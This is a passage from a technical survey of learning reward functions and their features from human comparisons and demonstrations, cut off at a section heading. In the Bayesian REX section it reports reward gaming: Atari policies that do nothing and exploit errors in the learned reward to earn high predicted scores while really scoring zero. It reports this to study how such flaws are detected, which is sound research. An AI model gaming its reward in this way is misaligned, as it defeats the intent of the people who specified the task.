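# Learning reward features from human feedback and choosing data to refine them

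## Rewards built from features

A reward function is a rule that gives a behaviour a score. Engineers train or program a system to maximize that score, so the system has no incentive to account for anything the rule leaves out. Programmers can write the rule by hand for a simple goal, but not for most of what people want from a robot or a language model, so the field of reward learning estimates it from human feedback. The estimate is called a reward model. It usually scores behaviour through features, which are measurable aspects of the behaviour, and much of the difficulty of reward learning is in getting the features right.

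### The parts of a reward

A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop and a person sitting beside it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) uses a similar example. At each moment the robot has a raw state, a list of numbers for its joint angles and the positions of the objects around it. The whole movement, from picking the mug up to setting it down, is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions written τ.

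The person cares about three features: whether the mug stays upright, how far it stays from the laptop, and how far it stays from her. She does not care about joint angles. To use these features, the robot needs a feature function for each one, which computes the feature's value from the raw state. For uprightness, this could be the cosine of the mug's tilt, which is 1 when the mug stands straight and 0 when it lies on its side.

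Two engineers may agree that a feature such as distance to the laptop matters, yet write different feature functions to compute it. If one uses straight-line distance and the other uses horizontal distance, a mug held half a metre directly above the keyboard scores 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second. Only the horizontal measure matches the danger of a spill.

A weight expresses how much a feature counts, and in which direction. With the weights collected in a list w and the features in a list φ, the standard reward is a weighted sum:

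R(τ) = w · φ(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + w₃φ₃(τ)

Here φ(τ) is the sum of the feature values over all the states in the trajectory. This form is flexible because the features themselves can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, if tilt matters only near the laptop, the reward can still be a weighted sum if one feature measures "tilt while near the laptop". With a separate feature for every combination of state and action, a weighted sum can represent any reward.

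### From scores to choices

People rarely report rewards as numbers, but they can say which of two movements they prefer. To learn from such answers one needs an assumption about how they depend on the reward, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, named for the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

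P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose uprightness has weight 2 and distance to the laptop has weight 1. Suppose also that both movements pass equally far from the person, so her feature cancels out. Each movement is recorded at three moments, with distances in metres.

| Movement | Uprightness | Distance to laptop | Reward with w = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 | 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 7.4 |
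| B | 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.5 | 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.9 | 6.9 |

Movement A keeps the mug level but passes close to the laptop, while B swings wide and tilts the mug. The feature difference is (0.5, −0.5), so the reward difference is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Under the model, the person mildly prefers A, choosing it with probability about 0.62 and B with probability about 0.38.

Doubling both weights would raise this chance to 0.73 without changing the ranking of any pair of movements, so the overall size of the weights measures how consistently the person chooses. An answer of "A" is evidence that a unit of uprightness counts for more than a unit of laptop distance. It gives no evidence about the weight on distance to the person, because the two movements do not differ in that feature.

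### Kinds of feedback

Comparisons like these are one of several ways people give evidence about a reward. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes the main ones for robot arms. In a demonstration, the person guides the arm through the whole task. In a correction, the robot moves on its own and the person pushes it partway through, changing one stretch of the movement. In a comparison, also called a preference query, the person watches two behaviours and picks the better one. Mehta and Losey also allow longer rankings. A rating is a score for a single behaviour, such as seven out of ten, and is more common outside physical interaction.

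The earliest work learned rewards from demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning derives a reward function from observed behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) takes this definition from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The definition has hardly changed since, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) still poses the problem as estimating an unknown reward from expert demonstrations.

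Abbeel and Ng use highway driving to explain why a system should learn a reward instead of copying the demonstrator. Traffic is different each time, so replaying the expert's path would cause a crash, but a reward can carry over to traffic that the expert never encountered.

Learning from demonstrations also requires a model of how people produce them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assumes that a person chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to e^R(τ), so good trajectories are likely and slightly worse ones are only slightly less likely. With just two trajectories to choose from, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, and much of the later work uses this connection to combine several kinds of feedback.

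### A short list or the raw input

An engineer who sets out to learn the mug reward has to decide what the reward model may look at.

One option is to write down the three features and learn only three weights. This takes little data. Abbeel and Ng prove that their method comes within ε of the demonstrator's performance, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number m of demonstrations satisfies

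m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features and γ, a number below 1, discounts rewards that come later. With δ at 0.05, going from 3 features to 300 multiplies the required number by nearly 200. This is a worst-case guarantee and a loose one. The growth also depends on the method: Ziebart and colleagues give error bounds for their own that rise only with the logarithm of the number of features. Still, a short list leaves fewer rewards for the data to tell apart.

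A short list of features leaves out some of what a person cares about. If she also dislikes fast movements near her face, and no feature records speed, no setting of the three weights will make the robot slow down. Worse, the robot will fit her feedback to the features it has, and may infer that she wants more distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues think that even expert designers cannot write a complete list in advance for most real tasks.

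The other option is to train a neural network on the raw state and have it learn which features matter. In principle, the network can use anything the sensors record. But many reward functions fit the same feedback. As Bobu and colleagues point out, a single demonstration that keeps the cup away from the laptop is equally consistent with a person who wants the cup upright or who likes curved paths. Only more, and more varied, data can rule those explanations out, and people have to produce it by hand. A reward model that has learned to favor curved paths will seem correct on the desk where it was trained but go wrong on another.

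Mehta and Losey choose the network anyway because, they argue, robots will inevitably face tasks for which nobody programmed features. To get more training data from each human input, they automatically generate variations on the person's movement and train the network to score the original higher. They also let an engineer add any known features to the raw state, which recovers some of the structure that a short list of features provides.

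### Early work: given features, then built ones

The first methods took the list of features as given. Abbeel and Ng built a highway simulator with 15 features, five for the car's lateral position (three lanes and the ground on either side) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm then looked for feature weights under which the demonstrator outscored every policy (a rule for choosing actions) found so far by the widest margin. It computed the best policy for those weights, added it to the collection and repeated the search.

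The researchers judged by their own inspection that the learned driving resembled the demonstrated style in all five cases, since there was no true reward to check against. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for careful driving and +0.234 for a style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, with the same list of features used for both.

The method guarantees performance, but it may never recover the true weights. If the learner's average feature values match the demonstrator's, the two score the same under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features. This argument depends on the feature list being complete. Abbeel and Ng show that if part of the true reward lies outside the features, the loss can grow in proportion to the largest value of that part.

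Many sets of weights make the same demonstrations optimal, including the useless set in which every weight is zero. Ziebart and colleagues offer a principled way to choose among them, which is to fit an exponential model that makes the observed trajectories as probable as possible. They tested it on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 22 features for things like road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the real one, against 72.4 percent for a model that predicted the fastest route. The improvement was modest, and the setting was favorable because the road map already recorded the features, while no such map exists for a setting like a kitchen.

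Abbeel and Ng ended their paper by asking for ways to construct features automatically. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) describes one. The algorithm starts with many simple component features, such as "the speed is 1" or "the car is in the middle lane". It alternates between finding a reward that fits the demonstrations and growing a regression tree, a branching series of tests on the components, that reproduces this reward. Each path through the tree is a new feature, a logical conjunction of components. In the mug example, the tree could combine "tilted by more than ten degrees" and "within 30 centimetres of the laptop" into a feature that is on only when both are true. No weighted sum of the two separate features can express this.

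On a simulated highway with many irrelevant components, the method mispredicted a law-abiding driver's actions 22.9 percent of the time. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which cannot discard features, mispredicted them 38.6 percent of the time, close to the random baseline's 42.7 percent. A rival method that built new features without first selecting among the existing ones had an error rate of 27.2 percent, no better than the 27.0 percent of its linear version. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the number of irrelevant features. Selecting features therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as constructing them.

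In 2013, Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still built features as conjunctions, but inferred a joint probability distribution over the features, their number and their weights. On a toy grid whose true reward depended on two distances, their method found 4 features, while the earlier algorithm produced 21. They also predicted San Francisco taxi routes, using 500 trips. Their method matched 48.7 percent of the route distance, compared with 42.8 percent for the maximum entropy method with the uncombined features. However, an existing Bayesian method given the same uncombined features reached 46.9 percent, so building new features contributed at most about two points of the gain.

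Neither approach scaled. An expert still had to supply the components, so the reward could not capture an aspect that nobody had listed. The number of candidate features also grows exponentially, because a conjunction can include each component, include its negation or leave it out. M components therefore give 3^M possibilities, which is about 600 trillion for the 31 components in Choi and Kim's highway test. Their algorithm samples from this space instead of searching all of it, but to judge a proposed feature it must work out optimal behaviour under the changed reward, which takes a lot of computation in any large environment.

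In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun acknowledged a year later that the 2010 algorithm also needs discrete features and assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Their new method drops both requirements and learns a smooth non-linear reward, but the user must still provide the features. Logical conjunctions are especially poorly suited to a robot arm, which moves through continuous space and learns from people who are not experts.

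*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) criticised the conjunction methods because they could represent only a limited set of non-linear rewards, and used neural networks instead. Later versions took the raw state as input, which removed the need for a hand-made list of features but brought back the problem that many wrong rewards fit the demonstrations.

### Three unknowns

Suppose the trained robot carries the mug straight over the laptop. Its reward may have no feature for the laptop. It may have one that measures straight-line distance, so that half a metre overhead counts as safe. Or the feature may be correct but have too low a weight. The robot's mistake looks the same in all three cases, but which features exist, how each is computed and how much weight each gets are separate unknowns.

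A wrong weight, a wrongly defined feature and a missing feature call for different evidence. More comparisons can raise a weight that is too low, but they cannot change a feature from straight-line distance to horizontal distance while the feature function stays fixed. The person has to teach the feature itself, for instance with what Bobu and colleagues call feature traces, which are movements that lead the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak. If there is no feature for the laptop, somebody or something must first notice that it is missing. Abbeel and Ng treated only the weights as unknown. A neural network trained on raw states has to learn which features matter, how to define them and how to weight them all at once, from feedback that people usually gave with only the task in mind.

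## Fitting the weights when the features are known

If an engineer has listed every feature that matters to the person with the mug and computes each one correctly, only the weights are unknown. The robot can get most of what it needs from her answers to comparisons. Estimating weights from comparisons is a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements.

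### From answers to weights

For each comparison, let d be the features of the movement she chose minus the features of the one she rejected. The reward is a weighted sum, so the difference in reward is w · d, and the Bradley-Terry probability of her answer is

p = σ(w · d), where σ is the logistic function

This is logistic regression with feature differences as inputs and no constant term. If each answer depends only on her weights and the pair in front of her, the probability of all her answers together is the product of these terms. The logarithm of that product is the log-likelihood:

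ℓ(w) = Σᵢ log σ(w · dᵢ)

The best-fitting weights maximize ℓ. Reversing the sign of ℓ and averaging over the comparisons gives the binary cross-entropy loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as the training objective for neural reward models. When the features are fixed, every local maximum of ℓ is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a worse one. The gradient is Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)dᵢ. Each answer therefore moves the weights towards its feature difference, strongly if the current weights made the answer seem unlikely and barely if they already predicted it with confidence.

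If some set of weights ranks every pair the way she did, doubling those weights makes her answers even more probable, so no finite weights maximize the likelihood and the fitting never converges. This happens easily with ten answers and several features, so practitioners limit the length of w or penalize large weights.

Researchers still use the method on small sets of human judgments. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) fits weights to people's judgments of which of two layouts is closer to a reference, with ten real pairs for each of five references. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses people's votes, 795 in one stage and 1,096 in another, to fit language models' ratings together with weights on the style features of their answers.

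### A distribution over weights

A single estimate hides how many other weights would explain the answers almost as well. The Bayesian version keeps track of all of them. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over weights before any answers, and multiplies it by the likelihood of each answer:

P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × Πᵢ σ(w · dᵢ)

The result, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior. It serves as the prior for the next question.

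Suppose there are only three candidates for the weights on uprightness and distance to the laptop, all equally likely. The person prefers A, and the feature difference is (1, −1).

| Candidate w | Prior | w · d | Likelihood of "A" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| (0, 1) | 0.33 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

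Dividing the products by their sum, 0.50, gives the last column. If the robot repeats the question and she now picks B, the posterior becomes 0.31, 0.39 and 0.31. The two answers do not cancel out, because contradicting herself is evidence that she is close to indifferent, which favors the middle candidate.

Real weights vary continuously, and a list of candidates soon grows too long, since 20 possible values for each of ten weights give about 10 trillion combinations. Researchers therefore sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses a version called Metropolis-Hastings. In its simplest form, the algorithm proposes a small random step from the current weights w to w′, then divides prior times likelihood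 at w′ by prior times likelihood at w. If the ratio is greater than 1, the walk moves to w′. Otherwise it moves there with a probability equal to the ratio, and stays at w the rest of the time.

In the example, a step from (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 1) has a ratio of 0.27 / 0.50, so the walk accepts it 54 percent of the time. The constant that makes the posterior sum to one cancels in the ratio, so there is no need to compute it. After thousands of steps, the average of the visited points estimates the weights, and their spread measures the uncertainty of that estimate.

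### What comparisons cannot reveal

Some parts of a reward cancel out of every comparison, so more answers cannot reveal them. A constant c added to the reward cancels because (R(A) + c) − (R(B) + c) = R(A) − R(B). So does any term with the same value for both options, such as one that depends only on the arm's shared starting position. Comparisons can therefore show that one movement is better than another, but not whether either is good enough to carry out.

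Rating systems fix the constant by convention. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, typically require the scores to sum to zero, while *RSI Arena* sets the average model's score to 1,000 points.

We also can't determine the scale of the weights separately from the noise. Adding a factor β for the person's consistency makes the probability p = σ(βw · d). Doubling β and halving w leaves every probability unchanged, so an engineer has to fix one of them. Bıyık and colleagues set β to 1 for comparisons and restrict w to a length of at most 1.

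That convention can cause problems if the features have small numerical ranges. With a feature difference of (1, −1), weights of length 1 give a probability of at most 0.80. The model then still gives the opposite answer about a one in five chance, even if the person would never choose it. Bıyık and colleagues note that a robot can learn β along with the weights, which makes the features easier to design. They evaluate the estimated weights only by their direction, using the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights.

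A feature that never differs within a pair, like distance to the person in the mug example, has a zero entry in every d, so its weight doesn't affect the likelihood. The feedback also can't separate the weights of features that always change together. If every pair trades one unit of uprightness for one unit of laptop distance, the answers depend only on w₁ − w₂, so weights of (1, 0) and (2, 1) fit equally well. A feature is underspecified when the feedback doesn't contain enough information to determine its weight.

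When feedback doesn't determine a feature's weight, the estimate depends on the prior, sometimes in unintended ways. For example, a prior might be uniform over all weight vectors of length at most 1. If a user's answers then push the weight on uprightness to 0.9, the weight on distance to the person must lie between −0.44 and 0.44, even though her answers gave no information about distance. Later methods correct the prior for this effect.

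### Measuring what the data leave open

The Fisher information matrix shows which weights the answers determine and how precisely. It measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around a given w. Differentiating ℓ twice, and using the fact that the slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), gives

I(w) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

Each dᵢdᵢᵀ is a square table with a row and a column for every feature, and its entries are products of feature differences. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when both answers are equally likely, and falls to about 0.01 when the model gives one answer a probability of 99 percent. So a comparison is informative about a combination of weights when the two movements differ in the same combination of features and the answer is hard to predict. Comparing two identical movements adds no information, even though p(1 − p) is at its peak, because d is zero.

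Suppose the true weights are (0.71, 0.71) and the person answers 100 comparisons with difference (1, −1). Each has p = 0.5, so the matrix is

[ 25  −25 ]
[ −25  25 ]

The information is 50 in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, and zero in the direction that raises both. With many answers, the standard error in each of these directions is roughly one over the square root of the information. The robot can therefore estimate the trade-off between the two weights to within about 0.14, but the answers don't help it estimate their common level.

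Another 100 comparisons in which only uprightness differs, by one unit, add 22 to the top-left entry. The least certain direction now has information of about 8.7, which gives a standard error of 0.34. Repeating the first question 100 more times would have left the information in the least certain direction at zero.

The matrix depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so in practice an engineer evaluates it at an estimate of the weights or averages it over posterior samples. It is also computed only for the listed features, so it does not show the bias that a missing feature can cause in the weights.

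### Starting from demonstrations

Comparisons are a slow way to begin. As Bıyık and colleagues point out, a choice between two movements carries at most one bit of information. A demonstration reflects all the features at once, but people find robot arms hard to steer. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, proposed a method named DemPref that uses demonstrations to form a rough prior and comparisons to refine it. Starting from a uniform distribution over weights of length at most 1, they set

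P(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β_D w · Σ φ(τ_D))

where the sum runs over the demonstrated trajectories τ_D, and β_D expresses how far to trust them. At β_D = 0 the demonstrations count for nothing. The journal article by Bıyık and colleagues, which appeared in print in 2022 and extends DemPref, uses 0.02 in most experiments and 0.2 in one where the demonstrations were free of human error.

The formula takes a shortcut by not dividing by the total over all possible trajectories, as a full likelihood would. That total also depends on w. Without the division, a feature that has the same positive value in every possible trajectory still pushes its weight up, although it cannot explain why the person chose this movement over others.

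Even so, the prior helped considerably in simulation. Palan and colleagues chose true weights for three tasks, generated demonstrations by computer and ran each condition eight times. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, the estimate came as close to the true weights as it did with comparisons alone after 30 for a simulated car, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for a robot arm reaching towards a goal.

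Fifteen people then trained a physical robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, with five demonstrations. Participants judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref and preferred to use DemPref (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find DemPref easier, and several complained about the 45 seconds it took to generate each comparison.

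The robots trained on demonstrations alone often did not move toward the goal. The method had put too much weight on avoiding the block. This did little harm in the training setup, but in one test setup the block was closer to the arm, and the learned penalty for approaching it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

More demonstrations can make the prior worse. In the simulated arm task, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the task's low-quality demonstrations, which concentrated the prior further from the true weights.

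People may also demonstrate something other than what they want. Palan and colleagues cite *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017), which found that people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do. Weights fitted to their driving would therefore favor too aggressive a style, and more demonstrations from the same drivers would only reinforce that error.

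Comparisons can correct a misleading prior, but doing so takes extra questions. Suppose poor demonstrations leave (0, 1) sixteen times as probable as the true weights, (1, 0). With the earlier feature difference of (1, −1), each answer of "A" multiplies the odds of the true weights by about 2.7, and each "B" divides them by the same amount. A person with weights (1, 0) answers "A" 73 percent of the time, so the robot needs about six questions just to reach even odds.

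For a fixed set of data, the order of demonstrations and comparisons does not affect the posterior, because their likelihoods are multiplied together. The order matters when the robot chooses its questions based on what it already knows. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their model and rule for choosing questions, putting demonstrations first gives at least as much information as putting them last. In 100 simulated runs per task, the advantage was consistent but small.

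Corrections add one more likelihood term to the same product, as Mehta and Losey explain. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) note that different types of feedback may inform one another but may also carry their own biases.

### Linearity and noise

All of this assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. An engineer can check this assumption by adding the product of two features as an extra input to the regression and testing whether its weight differs from zero.

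In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) fitted weights for 15 drivers on four hand-written features, such as keeping to the lane and avoiding collisions, and then added one non-linear feature learned by a neural network. Accuracy on 75 held-back comparisons improved by 2 to 21 percent for 14 of the drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the original features already predicted best. So for most of these drivers, a weighted sum of the four features was too simple, but one that included the learned feature did well.

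The assumption of a single noise level is harder to defend, because a pool of annotators may include both careful people and people who click at random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a separate temperature for each annotator, where 1 gives the standard model and 0 gives random answers.

Ignoring such differences between annotators both shrinks and distorts the weights. Suppose half the annotators answer at random. A true reward difference of 1 is then estimated as 0.47, and a difference of 4 as 1.05, so a feature that matters four times as much as another seems to matter only about twice as much. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

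Noise also varies between questions for the same person. When people have to choose between two nearly equal movements, their answers mean little, so Bıyık and colleagues tested an "About Equal" option. In their model, a user comparing two movements with the same reward chooses this option 46 percent of the time. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they had this option.

### How well real answers fit the model

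The largest tests of the Bradley-Terry model use Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. Each language model gets one score, which is the same regression with an identity feature for each language model. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the fit on Arena votes and on records from seven games and sports. Their main test estimates scores on one part of the data and adds them as extra inputs on the rest, where they should not help if Bradley-Terry holds. They used a variant of this test for the Arena, and rejected Bradley-Terry on all eight datasets.

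The failure had little effect on prediction. On the Arena data, simple Elo ratings, which keep one score per model and update it after each vote, had an average loss of 0.6607. A method that estimated a separate win rate for every pair had a loss of 0.6619, and giving each outcome a 50% chance would result in 0.693. Tang and colleagues suggest that simple ratings do well elsewhere because each player has few games. That explanation is weaker for the Arena, where each model had about 23,000 votes, so the departures there are probably small on average.

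The Bradley-Terry model's errors are larger for similar options. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in 1.8 million Arena votes that choices between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry scores predict, compared with 1.12 times for different models from one lab. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. A correction with four to six parameters roughly halved the error in the odds between related models on held-out votes but barely changed the leaderboard order.

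If the same holds for comparisons of robot movements, a person will be more consistent about two movements that differ only in tilt than about two that differ in every feature, even when the reward gap is the same. A robot that asked about tilt in isolation and about other features in mixed pairs would then overestimate how much tilt matters.

Cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, are a different kind of failure because no set of scores can reproduce them. Noise alone produces some cycles, so a raw count is weak evidence of truly cyclic preferences. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which elicits film preferences from language models, therefore compares the observed cycles with those in data simulated from the fitted scores. Singh and Davidov prove that their tests cannot detect cyclic preferences unless the data include all three comparisons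 within some inconsistent triple. If each person sees only fresh pairs, cycles can go completely undetected.

The predicted probabilities need checking even when the ranking is right. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used two datasets of about 80,000 comparisons each to recalibrate the preference probabilities of open reward models. After recalibration on half of each dataset, the probabilities matched people's recorded choices in the other half more closely than the original ones did.

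## Learning features from comparisons alone

More answers improve the weights on a fixed list of features but never add a feature to the list. However, the Bradley-Terry probability of an answer depends on the feature functions as well as the weights, so if a neural network computes a feature, the same comparison labels can train the network and the weights together.

### One learned feature beside four written ones

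Katz and colleagues did this in a driving simulator. A person watches two possible paths for a blue car, which shares the road with a red car that changes lanes, and picks the better one. Four hand-written features score the blue car on staying in its lane, keeping its speed, pointing along the road and avoiding the red car. A neural network supplies a fifth, so the reward at each moment is

r(s) = w_h · φ_h(s) + w_n φ_n(s)

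where h marks the hand-written part and n the network's part. The network is small, with one hidden layer of 100 units. Its inputs are the blue car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the red car. A hyperbolic tangent keeps the output between −1 and 1, which is similar to the range of the hand-written features.

Training minimizes the same cross-entropy loss as before, but the predicted probabilities now depend on the network's parameters as well as on the weights.

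When the network changes, the old weights may no longer be the best ones. Katz and colleagues therefore started with weights fitted to the hand-written features alone. They then updated the network every epoch (one full pass through the training answers) and the weights only every twentieth epoch, which they found worked better. Multiplying a learned weight by a learned feature also removes the guarantee that every local optimum is a global one, so the result can depend on the random starting values. They trained the model 40 times per driver and kept the five networks that predicted best on validation answers.

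Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, 70 for training and 30 for validation. The algorithm chose these questions based on each driver's earlier answers. It used only paths that were optimal for some set of weights, because the most informative pairs can look unrealistic. On 75 test questions that were the same for everyone, the learned feature improved accuracy for all but one driver.

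The researchers also picked the highest-scoring of 10,000 paths for each driver. With the written features alone, the paths were almost identical for all but one driver, who had often chosen to go backwards. With the learned feature, the paths varied from driver to driver and were safe, except for the driver whose accuracy had not improved, so a feature can make the chosen behaviour worse even when it adds nothing to prediction.

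Katz and colleagues tried learning more than one extra feature and found the additional ones redundant, probably because a sum such as w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) is a single function of s, which one sufficiently flexible network can represent. Separate learned features become useful when people weigh them differently, as with features shared across many raters.

For one driver, the learned feature was highest when the car pointed straight down the road and dropped near the red car and off the road, so it partly repeated the written features. It also treated positions ahead of and behind the red car alike, because the network received only the distance between the two cars. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the feature showed that this driver preferred to be in front. Even when a feature is learned, an engineer still has to choose inputs that contain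 the relevant information.

### The last layer as a list of features

A deep reward model has the same structure, but its features are learned instead of written by hand. Its last hidden layer turns the input into a list of numbers, φ(s), and its final layer multiplies them by weights and adds them up, giving R(s) = w · φ(s). Mathematically, the hidden activations are the features, though engineers rarely call them that when they train such a model.

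Suppose the person chooses A over B, and the model gave this answer probability p. The gradients of the log-likelihood are

for the weights: (1 − p)(φ(A) − φ(B))

for the features of A: (1 − p)w

for the features of B: −(1 − p)w

The weights thus move towards the difference in features, as they do when the features are fixed. The features of A also move along w, and those of B move against it. The answer gives no signal in feature directions perpendicular to w, so what the network represents in those directions depends on its starting values and any other training.

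A few dozen comparisons are therefore a weak basis for learning features. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, worried that features trained only on a small set of preferences would overfit and miss aspects that matter. Their method, Bayesian REX (reward extrapolation), adds self-supervised tasks, whose answers come from the recordings themselves.

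They tested it on five Atari games, with 12 ranked demonstrations per game. A network compressed each short stack of video frames into 64 features. From these features it had to

- predict which action came between two frames
- predict the features that would follow an action
- estimate how much time separated two frames
- reconstruct the picture

Brown and colleagues also trained the network on the usual comparison loss. They then froze everything except the final layer and sampled that layer's weights, w, by Markov chain Monte Carlo, holding the length of w at 1.

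Freezing the features makes sampling fast. The computer adds up each demonstration's features once, and every later proposal needs only a few multiplications. With 66 pairs from 12 demonstrations, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Older Bayesian methods that learn from demonstrations must recompute optimal behaviour for each proposal, which Brown and colleagues estimate takes more than ten hours per sample for these games.

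Policies trained on the average reward from the posterior outscored the best demonstration in all five games. In Beam Rider, for example, they averaged 5,505 points, against 1,332 for the best demonstration. When the features were learned by self-supervision without the comparison loss, scores were at most 180 in Beam Rider and zero in Enduro. Comparisons without self-supervision gave more than 3,800 in Beam Rider and more than 470 in Enduro, and combining the two beat comparisons alone in three of the five games. The ranking labels were still needed to find the features that a game's score depends on, which are not necessarily the ones that describe the game well.

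### Certain about the features

Bayesian REX infers a posterior over only the last layer's weights. This posterior shows which weights remain plausible if the frozen features are right, but it does not account for uncertainty about the features.

Brown and colleagues used the posterior to look for policies that exploit errors in the reward. For each policy they computed the average predicted reward and the 5th percentile, a pessimistic estimate that is lower than the predictions from 95 percent of the sampled weights. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps. Its real score was zero, but its average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary policies. Longer games had tended to be better in the demonstrations, and a small positive reward per step adds up. The do-nothing policy's 5th percentile was −1,557,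 compared with 31.5 for the same ordinary policy, so the pessimistic estimate exposed the problem.

The same check failed in Seaquest. A policy that did nothing had an average predicted score of 2,472 and a 5th percentile of 842, while no ordinary policy had an average above 56 or a 5th percentile above 26. Nearly all the sampled weights gave the same wrong answer. Adding one ranked stretch of idle play lowered the do-nothing policy's 5th percentile to −578. This corrected the score of a policy the researchers already knew to be bad, but it doesn't show that a new policy trained on the corrected reward would behave well.

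The pessimistic estimate can also reject good behaviour. In Breakout, one learned policy scored 401 points, while the best demonstration scored 32, yet the policy's pessimistic estimate, the 5th percentile, was −370. Brown and colleagues suggest that the policy hit layers of bricks that no demonstration had reached, so the rankings gave no evidence that this was good. Ranking one game by this policy above the demonstrations and one idle game below them corrected both predictions.

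### Reward trees

Neither a network's last layer nor a learned fifth feature is easy to interpret. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) replaces the network with a tree of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the speed at least 0.5?". The tests assign each moment of a trajectory to one leaf of the tree.

Each leaf is a feature that equals 1 for steps that end there and 0 for all others, and the leaf's reward is the feature's weight. If a ten-step movement has eight steps in a leaf with weight 1 and two in a leaf with weight −3, the movement's reward is 8 × 1 + 2 × (−3) = 2. This is still a weighted sum, but a person can see which rule produced each part.

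The algorithm learns the tree in four stages:

1. It estimates a score for each whole trajectory from the comparisons.
2. It spreads each score evenly over the trajectory's steps and sets a leaf's weight to the average of the steps that end there.
3. It repeatedly splits a leaf in two, choosing the test that most reduces the squared error, until the tree reaches a size limit.
4. It removes splits one at a time and keeps the tree size with the lowest prediction loss on the comparisons, after a penalty for each leaf.

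The rules can only combine measurements that somebody supplied, as was true of the conjunctions that Levine and colleagues built from demonstrations. For *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) worked with engineers to write 30 candidate measurements for fast jets, such as distance, altitude and roll. The tasks were to follow another aircraft, chase an erratic one and approach a runway. They report that the trees were competitive with neural reward models.

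Those tests used artificial evaluators, which in the main experiments made no mistakes and judged flights only by measurements on the list. The tests show that a tree can select useful features from 30 candidates, but not that it works when a useful feature is missing from the list. Spreading a score evenly over a flight can also credit the wrong moments. If good flights often pass through some harmless state, the leaf for that state also gets a positive weight, though an engineer might notice this in the tree.

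### Learned features are not unique

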